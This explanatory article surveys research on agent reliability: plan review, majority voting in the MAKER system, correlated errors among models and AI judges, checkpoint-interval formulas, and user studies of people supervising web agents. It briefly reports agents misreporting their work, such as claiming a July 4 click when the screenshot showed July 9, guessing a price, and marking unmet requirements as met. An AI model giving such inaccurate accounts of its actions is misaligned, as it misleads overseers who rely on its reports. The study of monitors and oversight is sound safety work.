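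A plan needs a different kind of review. Zhao and colleagues attribute 31% of decisive errors to unverified assumptions and 15% to ignored or forgotten requirements. In one run, the agent saw that `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder and built the folder somewhere else. A useful plan would list such assumptions with the evidence for each, and match every requirement to a step that meets it. The reviewer could then ask for a quick test of any assumption without evidence.

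In 32 of the 68 runs where Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence, that evidence was already in the record when the error entered. In the other 36, it appeared later, so no review of the record at the time of the error could have found it. It makes sense to review the brief before work starts, and the plan once the agent has explored its surroundings but before it builds much on what it found. A later check should compare the agent's main beliefs with the actual files, pages or messages.

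Continuous monitoring cannot yet replace these reviews. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial coding runs and flag those that could no longer succeed. Its flags were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of those runs and rarely gave warning while they could still be saved. Giving the monitor the task's requirements instead of just the task's name raised the share it caught from 18% to 29%. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%, so a reviewer should always have the original request alongside the agent's record.

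## A million-step puzzle solved without error: splitting the work and voting

Agents are poor at repairing an error that has already spread, so another approach is to catch each error before the next step begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER, which prompts a language model for the same step several times and accepts an answer only when it has a clear lead in votes. MAKER completed the 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without error. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would have made about 1,000 errors in a puzzle of this length.

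### One move per call

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose lab led the work, reasoning models solving the whole puzzle alone failed completely beyond about eight disks.

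MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt gives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk clockwise by one peg. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. The prompt doesn't include older replies, so old mistakes can't mislead the model as they did in the running-sum experiment.

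Splitting the work also makes voting affordable. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. A model that gets 99% of moves right would produce a correct block of 1,000 moves only 0.004% of the time, so correct replies would be rare, and matching pairs of them even rarer. Voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

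### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

MAKER keeps collecting replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, replies are independent, and all wrong replies give the same answer, which is the worst case for a vote.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped version. Every winning sequence has a partner like this, so the same ratio gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance of an error after voting is therefore

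P(wrong answer wins) = 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle with *p* = 0.99.

| Required lead | Error rate per move after voting | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

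Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right move by 99, so a lead of 5 would give the same 99% chance of success on a task of about 100 million moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. The average number of votes per move is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), so raising the lead from 3 to 4 takes only a third more calls.

A less reliable model requires many more votes. With *p* = 0.6, a 90% chance of completing the puzzle would require a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per move. If *p* is below 0.5, voting makes the result worse, because the wrong answer is more likely to win.

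### Models, cost and error rates

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random moves from the puzzle. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. They calculated that using it would save thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but they found OpenAI's service more dependable for millions of calls.

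Error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased. About 1 in 1,000 of gpt-4.1-mini's normal-length replies gave a wrong move. At that rate, the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The run needed over three million calls, almost all of them for the first three votes on each move.

MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one such reply, the model assumed it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. It then counted three legal moves, although it had been told there would be only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

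Long or badly formatted replies are rare, so discarding them barely changes the average error rate. It mainly reduces the number of moves that get two wrong replies in a row. If errors were independent, this would happen on only one or two moves in the entire puzzle. It happened far more often when Meyerson and colleagues counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

Their preliminary test had not revealed this. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs. But if 3 in every 10,000 moves reliably produced the same error, the full puzzle would contain about 300 such moves, and a random sample of 10,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Checking whether a model's errors are independent can therefore require a much longer pilot test than measuring its error rate.

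Move 10,241, which took 18 votes, came closest to going wrong. The right answer was to move disk 2 onto disk 13. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when it was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of these replies agreed on the move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The move was also illegal because it put disk 13 on top of disk 2, so a few lines of code enforcing the puzzle's rules would have rejected it.

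### Common-cause failure

Suppose again that the model gets 1% of moves wrong, but that 1% of those errors appear in every sample. About 100 wrong moves would then survive any vote, however large the required lead. For a 90% chance of completing the puzzle, at most about one error in 100,000 could appear in every sample.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Software engineers once hoped to avoid it by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions still failed together.

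The usual measure of the problem is the *beta factor*, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming. It is the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. If a pump fails 1% of the time and its beta factor is 10%, a shared cause disables every pump 0.1% of the time. Two pumps then fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding a third pump lowers this only to 0.10%. In the puzzle example, the beta factor is 1%.

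For a pair of components, the beta factor works much like the degree of dependence in THERP. It is less suitable when a shared cause makes errors more likely without making them certain. For example, an awkwardly written position might lower *p* from 0.999 to 0.7 for every sample, but the right answer would still win a long enough vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared causes never push the chance of a right answer below one half, correlation slows a majority vote but doesn't stop it from reaching the right answer. Move 10,241 was probably a case like this, because the right answer's lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew extra samples.

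Voting can't fix steps where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so a team that plans to use voting should estimate how common those steps are. The team can't tell this from the average error rate, because a 1% error rate could mean a small risk on every step or certain failure on one step in a hundred.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using several models avoids shared errors. They looked at hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

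| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Replacing weak voters with stronger ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to outvote.

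Agreement on wrong answers doesn't by itself show how much a vote is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *n* voters have an average correlation *c* between their errors, they are worth about

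*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text.

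Voting can also do worse than the best single model on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

Repeated samples from one model are usually even more alike. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Thirty samples from one model were worth only 1.1 independent ones. Changing the prompt may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter a different strategy for solving competition mathematics problems and found that this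 didn't improve the vote.

These results are consistent with MAKER's success, because voting corrects occasional slips much better than it corrects errors caused by ignorance or misunderstanding. A model that doesn't know a legal rule or a quantity will probably be wrong every time, whereas gpt-4.1-mini knew how to move a disk and only occasionally slipped.

### AI judges with the same blind spots

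Many harnesses use a second model call to judge an agent's work. If the judge runs on the same model, it may accept an error for the same reason the agent made it. Kim and colleagues tested judges that treated their own answers as correct. These judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

A judge from another company can have the same problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

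Suppose an agent and its judge share a blind spot that covers 30% of the agent's errors, and the judge misses 10% of the rest. The judge then misses 37% of all errors. Three judges with the same blind spot would still miss about 30%, even if they are otherwise independent and the harness acts on any objection.

The judges in both studies worked from memory, which probably makes shared errors more likely. A judge that can run a test or look up a record doesn't need to know the answer already. Access to evidence can matter more than the choice of model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved an action if two of them agreed. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Using different models lowered this only to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%.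 The exact figures depend on how the researchers programmed the simulation, but shared evidence is a real problem. In the failed runs where a manager garbled the task, judges who saw only the manager's version would have approved work on the wrong question, no matter how many of them voted.

A judge, like any other reviewer, needs the original request and direct access to the evidence. Human reviewers may have different blind spots from the model, but they also miss errors.

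### Most work doesn't come with an algorithm

One objection to MAKER is that the puzzle was unusually easy to split and check. The prompt contained a procedure for every move, and a short program can solve the whole puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, and leave the harder problem of finding one to future work.

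The result depended on the supplied algorithm, which divided the task into equal steps and ensured that each call needed only the current position and the previous move. By contrast, an agent fixing a bug doesn't know how many steps it will need, and a decision in one file may depend on something it read an hour earlier. If the harness leaves that information out of the prompt, every voter will lack it, and they may all make the same error.

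During the run, MAKER only had to detect when two answers matched, and it never compared votes with the known solution. This is easy for disk moves but difficult for paragraphs or code. Meyerson and colleagues did use the known solution beforehand, to measure error rates and choose the model and the vote lead required to accept an answer. Without right answers to test against, a team can't tell whether unanimous votes are correct or all contain the same error.

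Voting therefore has a fairly narrow use. If a program can check a step, the check usually takes less compute and is more reliable than a vote. Voting is most useful when answers are short and easy to compare but no program can check which is right, as when a model copies figures from scanned invoices. The vote also has to take place before the agent acts. For example, the harness can collect five proposed payments and make only the one that wins the vote.

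*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on this kind of work. Three models each read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed their official hazard codes, ten times per chemical. GPT-5-mini made no errors in its 90 runs, while Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30. Keeping only the codes that a majority reported corrected 36 of the 37 failures. Voting was far more reliable than either weaker model, but it still failed once, so it was no better than using GPT-5-mini alone.

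That one failure came from the voting rule. A server error removed Gemini's reply, the harness then required the remaining two models to agree, and Qwen left out a code. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the voting step as a component with its own error rate, which adding models cannot reduce. They calculate that a 5% failure rate in that step would largely erase the advantage over Gemini. The comparison between models is uncertain because it covers only nine chemicals, but the lost reply shows why a team should test what its harness does when a model's reply is missing.

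### Attempts to extend the method

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having the model find the steps itself instead of following a supplied plan. A version of MAKER for multiplying large numbers uses some model calls to generate ways to split the problem in two and others to vote on them, repeating the process until the pieces are small enough to solve. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit pairs, well above its accuracy alone. However, multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to divide the work.

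Later projects have also used puzzles. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses Towers of Hanoi again but accepts any legal route to the solution, so a wasteful move no longer counts as an error. *LEAD* (2026) adds Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of colored pieces must swap places, and uses one step per call as a baseline to improve on. Neither puzzle tests whether the method can handle vague instructions or missing information.

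Votes could also help decide which answers to review. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models to choose how many should agree before a system accepts an answer, depending on how harmful it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject it. A harness could accept answers with strong agreement and send the rest to a person or a more expensive check.

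How well this works depends on the task. In the MAKER run, with about one error per 1,000 replies, the first three votes would disagree on roughly 3,000 of the million moves. A program can easily check that 0.3% of the work, but it is still a lot for a person. In Kohli's test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. Reviewing all of those would have exposed about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have meant rereading two thirds of the work. The models were unanimous on the other 30 or so errors, so a harness that looked only for disagreement would have accepted them.

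## A study of 48 users: how often an agent should stop for confirmation

An agent that stops after every step for a person to check its work saves that person little work, but if it stops only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated how often an agent should stop in between, then tested the resulting schedules with 48 people. The schedules cut the time to finish a task correctly by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

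### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. On four of the tasks, participants checked the work only after the agent had finished, and seven of the eight disliked this.

Most participants followed the same four steps. They *confirmed* the result by comparing the final screen with what they wanted. If something was wrong, they *diagnosed* it by going through the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to *correct* that step and waited while it *redid* the work from there.

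The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. One agent reported clicking July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. Anyone who read only the list of actions would have missed this.

In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Three of these involved the cooking game Overcooked. The players saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the step that caused it, because the agent had kept going and they expected it to correct itself. In two other trials, participants downloaded the finished file and fixed a minor error themselves, which avoided the redo.

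### Calculating a schedule

The scheduler needs four inputs: the chance that the agent gets each step right, the time a user takes to confirm a result, the time to inspect one past step during diagnosis, and the time the agent takes to redo a step. It places the checks to minimize the expected time until the task is complete and correct. It works backward from the final step, which always has a check, and calculates where the next check should go after each earlier step. The time a user spends explaining a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because every error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it.

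The calculation assumes that everything after an error is wrong until someone corrects it, and that users always recognize a wrong result when they check. Once they approve a step, the scheduler treats all earlier steps as correct.

A rough formula shows how the inputs trade off. Let *C* be the time to confirm, *d* the time to inspect a step, *r* the time to redo one, *k* the number of steps between checks, and ε the error rate per step. An error falls, on average, about halfway between two checks. The user then inspects about *k*/2 steps and waits while the agent redoes about *k*/2. Balancing this against the cost of the checks gives

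*k* ≈ √(2*C*/(ε(*d* + *r*)))

For image editing, Zhou and colleagues' simulations used 91% accuracy per step, 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With these values, the formula gives a check about every four steps.

The schedule depends heavily on accuracy. In a 16-step version of the image-editing task, the scheduler put a check at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks dropped quickly as accuracy rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

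### The experiment

The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent with scripted errors and fixed running times, so that only the timing of the checks differed. Each person did two similar tasks in each of three domains, one with the calculated schedule and one with a single check at the end.

| Domain | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
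| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

The average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds. Nearly all of the benefit came from errors early in a task, where the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late, because the final check would have caught a late error almost as soon.

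Much of the saving was in waiting time. The agent's own work took up 78% of the average trial. The extra checks reduced time spent redoing work by 22% and time spent on diagnosis by 17%, but participants spent more time on confirmations in total. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would therefore save less than 13.54%, and might also lose time to the interruptions.

The reported time saving is also probably higher than users would get at the accuracies in the table. Each pair of compared trials contained an error, but at those accuracies about a third of runs would have none. Extra checks on those runs only add time. If the checks add about 4.5%, as they did when errors came late, the overall saving falls to 7% or 8%. Once about three quarters of runs had no errors, the same schedules would take more time than they saved. A team that switches to a more reliable agent should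 therefore recalculate the schedule.

The participants' preference may depend just as much on reliability, since they met an error in six of their seven trials. They also wanted more checks on tasks that seemed important or difficult, such as planning a trip, and fewer on filling a grocery cart. Zhou and colleagues point out that real agents often failed at filling shopping carts, so users' sense of difficulty is a poor substitute for measured error rates.

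In simulations, Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedules with checks at random steps. Too few random checks led to a lot of redone work, and too many wasted time on confirmations. With the right average number, random checks were only slightly slower than the calculated schedule. When all steps are about equally risky, the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

### The best interval when the agent redoes everything since the last check

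Many harnesses can't tell which step went wrong. They check the work every *k* steps, and if the check fails, they return the agent to the last checkpoint to redo the whole segment. Suppose a check costs as much as *c* steps. Each attempt at a segment then costs *k* + *c*, and passes with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. The agent needs 1/(1 − ε)^*k* attempts on average, so each step of finished work costs

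(1 + *c*/*k*)/(1 − ε)^*k* ≈ (1 + *c*/*k*)e^(ε*k*)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the added costs are small, this is about 1 + *c*/*k* + ε*k*. The checks add *c*/*k*, which falls as the interval gets longer, while the redone work adds ε*k*, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

*k* ≈ √(*c*/ε)

To find the exact minimum, let β = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the cost to zero gives *k*² + *ck* = *c*/β, and therefore

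*k* = (√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*)/2

For a check that costs as much as four steps and an error rate of 1%, β is 0.01005, and

*k* = (√(16 + 1,592) − 4)/2 ≈ 18

With an error rate of 0.1%, β is 0.0010005, and

*k* = (√(16 + 15,992) − 4)/2 ≈ 61

The square-root formula gives 20 and 63, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can go only about three times as long between checks. The table shows the work needed for each finished step, where 1 would mean no checks and no repeated work.

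| Steps between checks | Cost per step, 1% errors | Cost per step, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| 18 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| 61 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 7.61 | 1.25 |

The interval between checks can be approximate. At a 1% error rate, checking every 9 or every 36 steps instead of every 18 adds only 8% or 9% to the cost. Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it. A team that assumes 0.1% when the true rate is 1% will check every 61 steps, which raises the cost by about a third. Assuming 1% when the true rate is 0.1% raises it by about 10%.

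*c* depends on what the team wants to save. If a step takes the agent ten seconds and a reviewer takes 20 minutes to respond, a check adds as much elapsed time as 120 steps. At a 0.1% error rate, the best interval between checks is then about 290 steps.

### The Young–Daly rule

Operators of large computers have to decide how often to save their work, which is a similar problem, because a crash can destroy days of calculation. J. W. Young proposed a rule for this in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval* (1974), and J. Daly later refined it. If saving takes time *C* and the average time between crashes is μ, the computer should work for about √(2*C*μ) between saves.

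With μ = 1/ε, this is the square-root formula above with an extra factor of 2 under the root. For *C* = 4 steps and a 1% error rate, it gives 28 steps instead of 20. The results differ because a crash stops the computer at once and destroys, on average, only half a segment of work. An agent's error often goes unnoticed until the next check, and the harness then discards the whole segment. The users in Zhou and colleagues' study lost only the work after the first wrong step, so the formula for their schedule also contains a 2.

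Computers can make silent errors too, such as a flipped bit in memory. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied errors like these that are detected only after a delay. The delay hardly changes the best interval between saves, because it follows every error no matter how often the computer saves. But by the time the error is detected, all the saved copies may contain it.

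Suppose a harness saves the agent's work every 20 steps and keeps the last three copies, and an error takes 30 steps on average to surface. By Aupy and colleagues' formula, the chance that an error has reached all three copies could be as high as 26%. With ten copies, it is at most 0.25%.

They recommend running a check immediately before saving, so that the newest verified copy is good if the check is reliable. When saving takes much less time than checking, as it usually does for an agent whose work a person reviews, it makes sense to save several times between checks. If a check fails, the harness can search the copies for the last good one.

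### Testing the formula on GPT-6 Astra

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that the exact formula for *k* gives the lowest cost if errors are independent, the check is always correct, and its cost doesn't depend on segment length. They also ran a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to update a 16-digit number 16 times, each time multiplying it by one constant, adding another and keeping the last 16 digits. On separate calibration problems, the model made an error in 4.9% of steps. From that rate, they forecast that it would complete 45% of these 16-step chains without checks, and it completed 51 of 100.

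They then had a program check each segment and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula predicted that, of the intervals they tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would use the fewest calls in total, and the measurements matched the predictions in all three cases.

In a further test, Zhao, Guo and colleagues used calibration data to choose the method that would keep failures below 10% with the least compute. The options included voting, checking every step, and returning to a checkpoint after a failed segment. They chose a segment check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as forecast. An unchecked chain uses 16 calls and fails about half the time, so the checks almost eliminated failures with 58% more compute.

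These tests confirm the arithmetic of checking and redoing, but they leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the errors. The program had all the constants and combined them into a single calculation, so it could have solved the task without GPT-6 Astra. Most teams have no such program and have to rely on a model or a person, either of which can miss errors.

The forecasts held even though some numbers caused far more errors than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues also prove that if the error rate varies but always stays between two limits, whatever has happened so far, the average work per finished step lies between the formula's values at those limits. For a check that takes as much work as four steps and happens every 18 steps, error rates between 0.5% and 2% would mean 1.34 to 1.76 steps of work per finished step.

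### When some steps are riskier than others

Even spacing is best only if all steps are equally risky and take equal effort to check. If the error rate changes during a task, the formula can give a separate interval for each part. Suppose an agent makes errors in 4% of steps while it explores and plans, and in 0.5% afterward. With *c* = 4, it should stop every 8 steps at first and every 26 steps later. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the scheduler also placed its checks closer together there.

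If the error rate is constant, evenly spaced checks are best, because after a passed check the agent faces the same risk as at the start. Failed runs often contain an early first error even at a constant rate, so this pattern alone doesn't justify extra early checks. They make sense if errors are more frequent early on, or if there would otherwise be no check until the end.

A new kind of task also calls for more checks at first, because its error rate is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate and updating it after each confirmed step. For example, a team could begin as if it had seen nine correct steps and one error, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. After 40 more correct steps, the estimate would be 49 out of 50, or 98%, and the checks could be further apart.

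A harness can also respond to signs of trouble during a run. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a review as soon as it notices a problem, and adds scheduled reviews to catch problems the agent hasn't noticed. If a scheduled review finds the work doubtful but not clearly wrong, the agent continues and the next review comes sooner.

A check may also take longer when it covers more work. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with the calculated schedule, because users had fewer steps to consider. If a check takes half as long as the steps it covers, with no fixed time added, waiting saves nothing and the agent should stop after every step. Usually some of the time is fixed, such as the time a person needs to remember what the task was about. If a check takes as long as four steps, plus half a step for each step it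 covers, the best interval at a 1% error rate is 15 steps instead of 18.

### When checks miss errors

So far we have assumed that every check catches every error, but human reviewers miss some. Suppose each check misses 20% of bad segments, and errors that pass a check are never found later. On a 180-step task with a 1% error rate per step, checking every 18 steps gives a 68% chance of a correct result, compared with 16% without checks. Checking every 5 steps raises this only to 69%. More frequent checks find errors sooner, so less work has to be redone, but they miss about the same share of errors.

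The result is very different if later checks can still find an old error. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a long chain in which each step adds an error with probability *g*, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. In the long run, the share of steps with corrupted output is

*g*/(*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

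If *g* is 1%, a check that catches 90% of inherited errors keeps this share at 1.1%, and one that catches only half keeps it at 2.0%. Even a mediocre check works well because it has repeated chances to catch each error. Without checks, the whole chain eventually becomes corrupted.

The right calculation depends on why the check missed the error. As with voting, repeating a check helps with occasional slips but not with misunderstandings. If a check can never detect a fifth of the errors, then at an error rate of 1% per step, those errors alone would spoil 18% of 100-step tasks unless a different kind of check caught them.

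Using different kinds of checks can also save money. In an example from Zhao, Guo and colleagues with a 5% error rate, a cheap check costs 0.2 times as much as a step, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. A perfect segment check costs as much as two steps.

| Checks | Cost per finished step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
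| One cheap check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

Combining the checks uses the fewest resources because the less demanding check removes most errors immediately, leaving few for the more demanding one to find. An agent builder could similarly run automatic tests after every step and have a person review the work much less often. This works only if the person catches the errors that the tests miss.

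Anand and Singh also give a rule for when a better check is worth using. The extra work should be no more than the harm from a corrupted result, multiplied by the chance that the input is already corrupted, the chance that the step adds no new error, and the increase in the share of errors caught. Suppose a better check takes four more steps and catches 95% of errors instead of 70%. If 2% of inputs are corrupted, the check is worthwhile only if a corrupted result does at least as much harm as losing about 800 steps of work. If 20% are corrupted, the threshold is about 80 steps. Checks that take more work therefore belong where errors are likely or especially harmful.

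They are mainly concerned with a check that takes few resources but uses the same tool as the work. If the program that runs an agent's tests breaks, for example, the check may stop catching errors when the agent needs it most. They show that, under certain conditions, a harness should use this check until signs of trouble pass a threshold, then switch to an independent one. Their evidence comes almost entirely from simulations with error rates they chose, so anyone applying this to a real system would have to estimate the thresholds again.

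A team with a fixed budget also has to choose where to put its best checkers. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) studies a group of cheap agents corrected by a few expensive models. It proves that a simple method, placing the expensive models where they reduce error most per dollar, achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction under the paper's assumptions.

### When the agent can't redo the work

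All these schedules assume that an error only wastes time. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, needs a confirmation check wherever it falls in the schedule, and Zhou and colleagues suggest making such checks mandatory regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

The same reasoning shows when such a gate is worth adding. At a 1% error rate per step, an agent that has taken ten steps since its last check has a 9.6% chance of having made at least one error. A reliable check that takes four steps of work is worthwhile if acting on that error would do more harm than losing about 42 steps of work. Deleting a customer's data or paying the wrong supplier would usually do far more harm than that.

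## User studies of agent review: how many errors people catch

The schedules that Zhou and colleagues tested assume that users always recognize a wrong result when they check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people do. In the last of its three studies, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%.

A miss rate this high greatly reduces the value of a check. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of steps and a person checks its work every 18 steps. A 180-step task ends correctly 68% of the time if each check misses 20% of the segments that contain errors, but 42% of the time if each check misses 46%.

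### Three studies of a web agent

Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in to help the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

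In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries, which the researchers had made by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
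|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

However, each display came with its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may simply have been easier to find.

The third study compared Magentic-UI's standard display with a new one that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. They aimed to spend no more than five minutes on an answer and could use the web freely. The table's counts were calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

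| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors, but they didn't find more. It also made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true detection rate for either could be from about 33% to 74%, so the study can't rule out a difference in detection between the displays. People may well catch fewer errors in everyday use, because several participants said they wouldn't normally put this much effort into checking.

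### Why showing the steps can mislead reviewers

A list of steps helps when the agent has left one out. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read the individual reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required. Participants found the citation and specification displays hard to follow when they lost track of the order of events.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible list of steps shows that the agent had a sensible plan, but not that it carried out each step correctly. For example, an agent can be right to compare annual passes with daily tickets to calculate a saving, even if one of the prices is a guess. The detection rate was lowest with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

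Another weakness of the new display was that its annotations came from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green check mark beside it, which looked like the result of an independent check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

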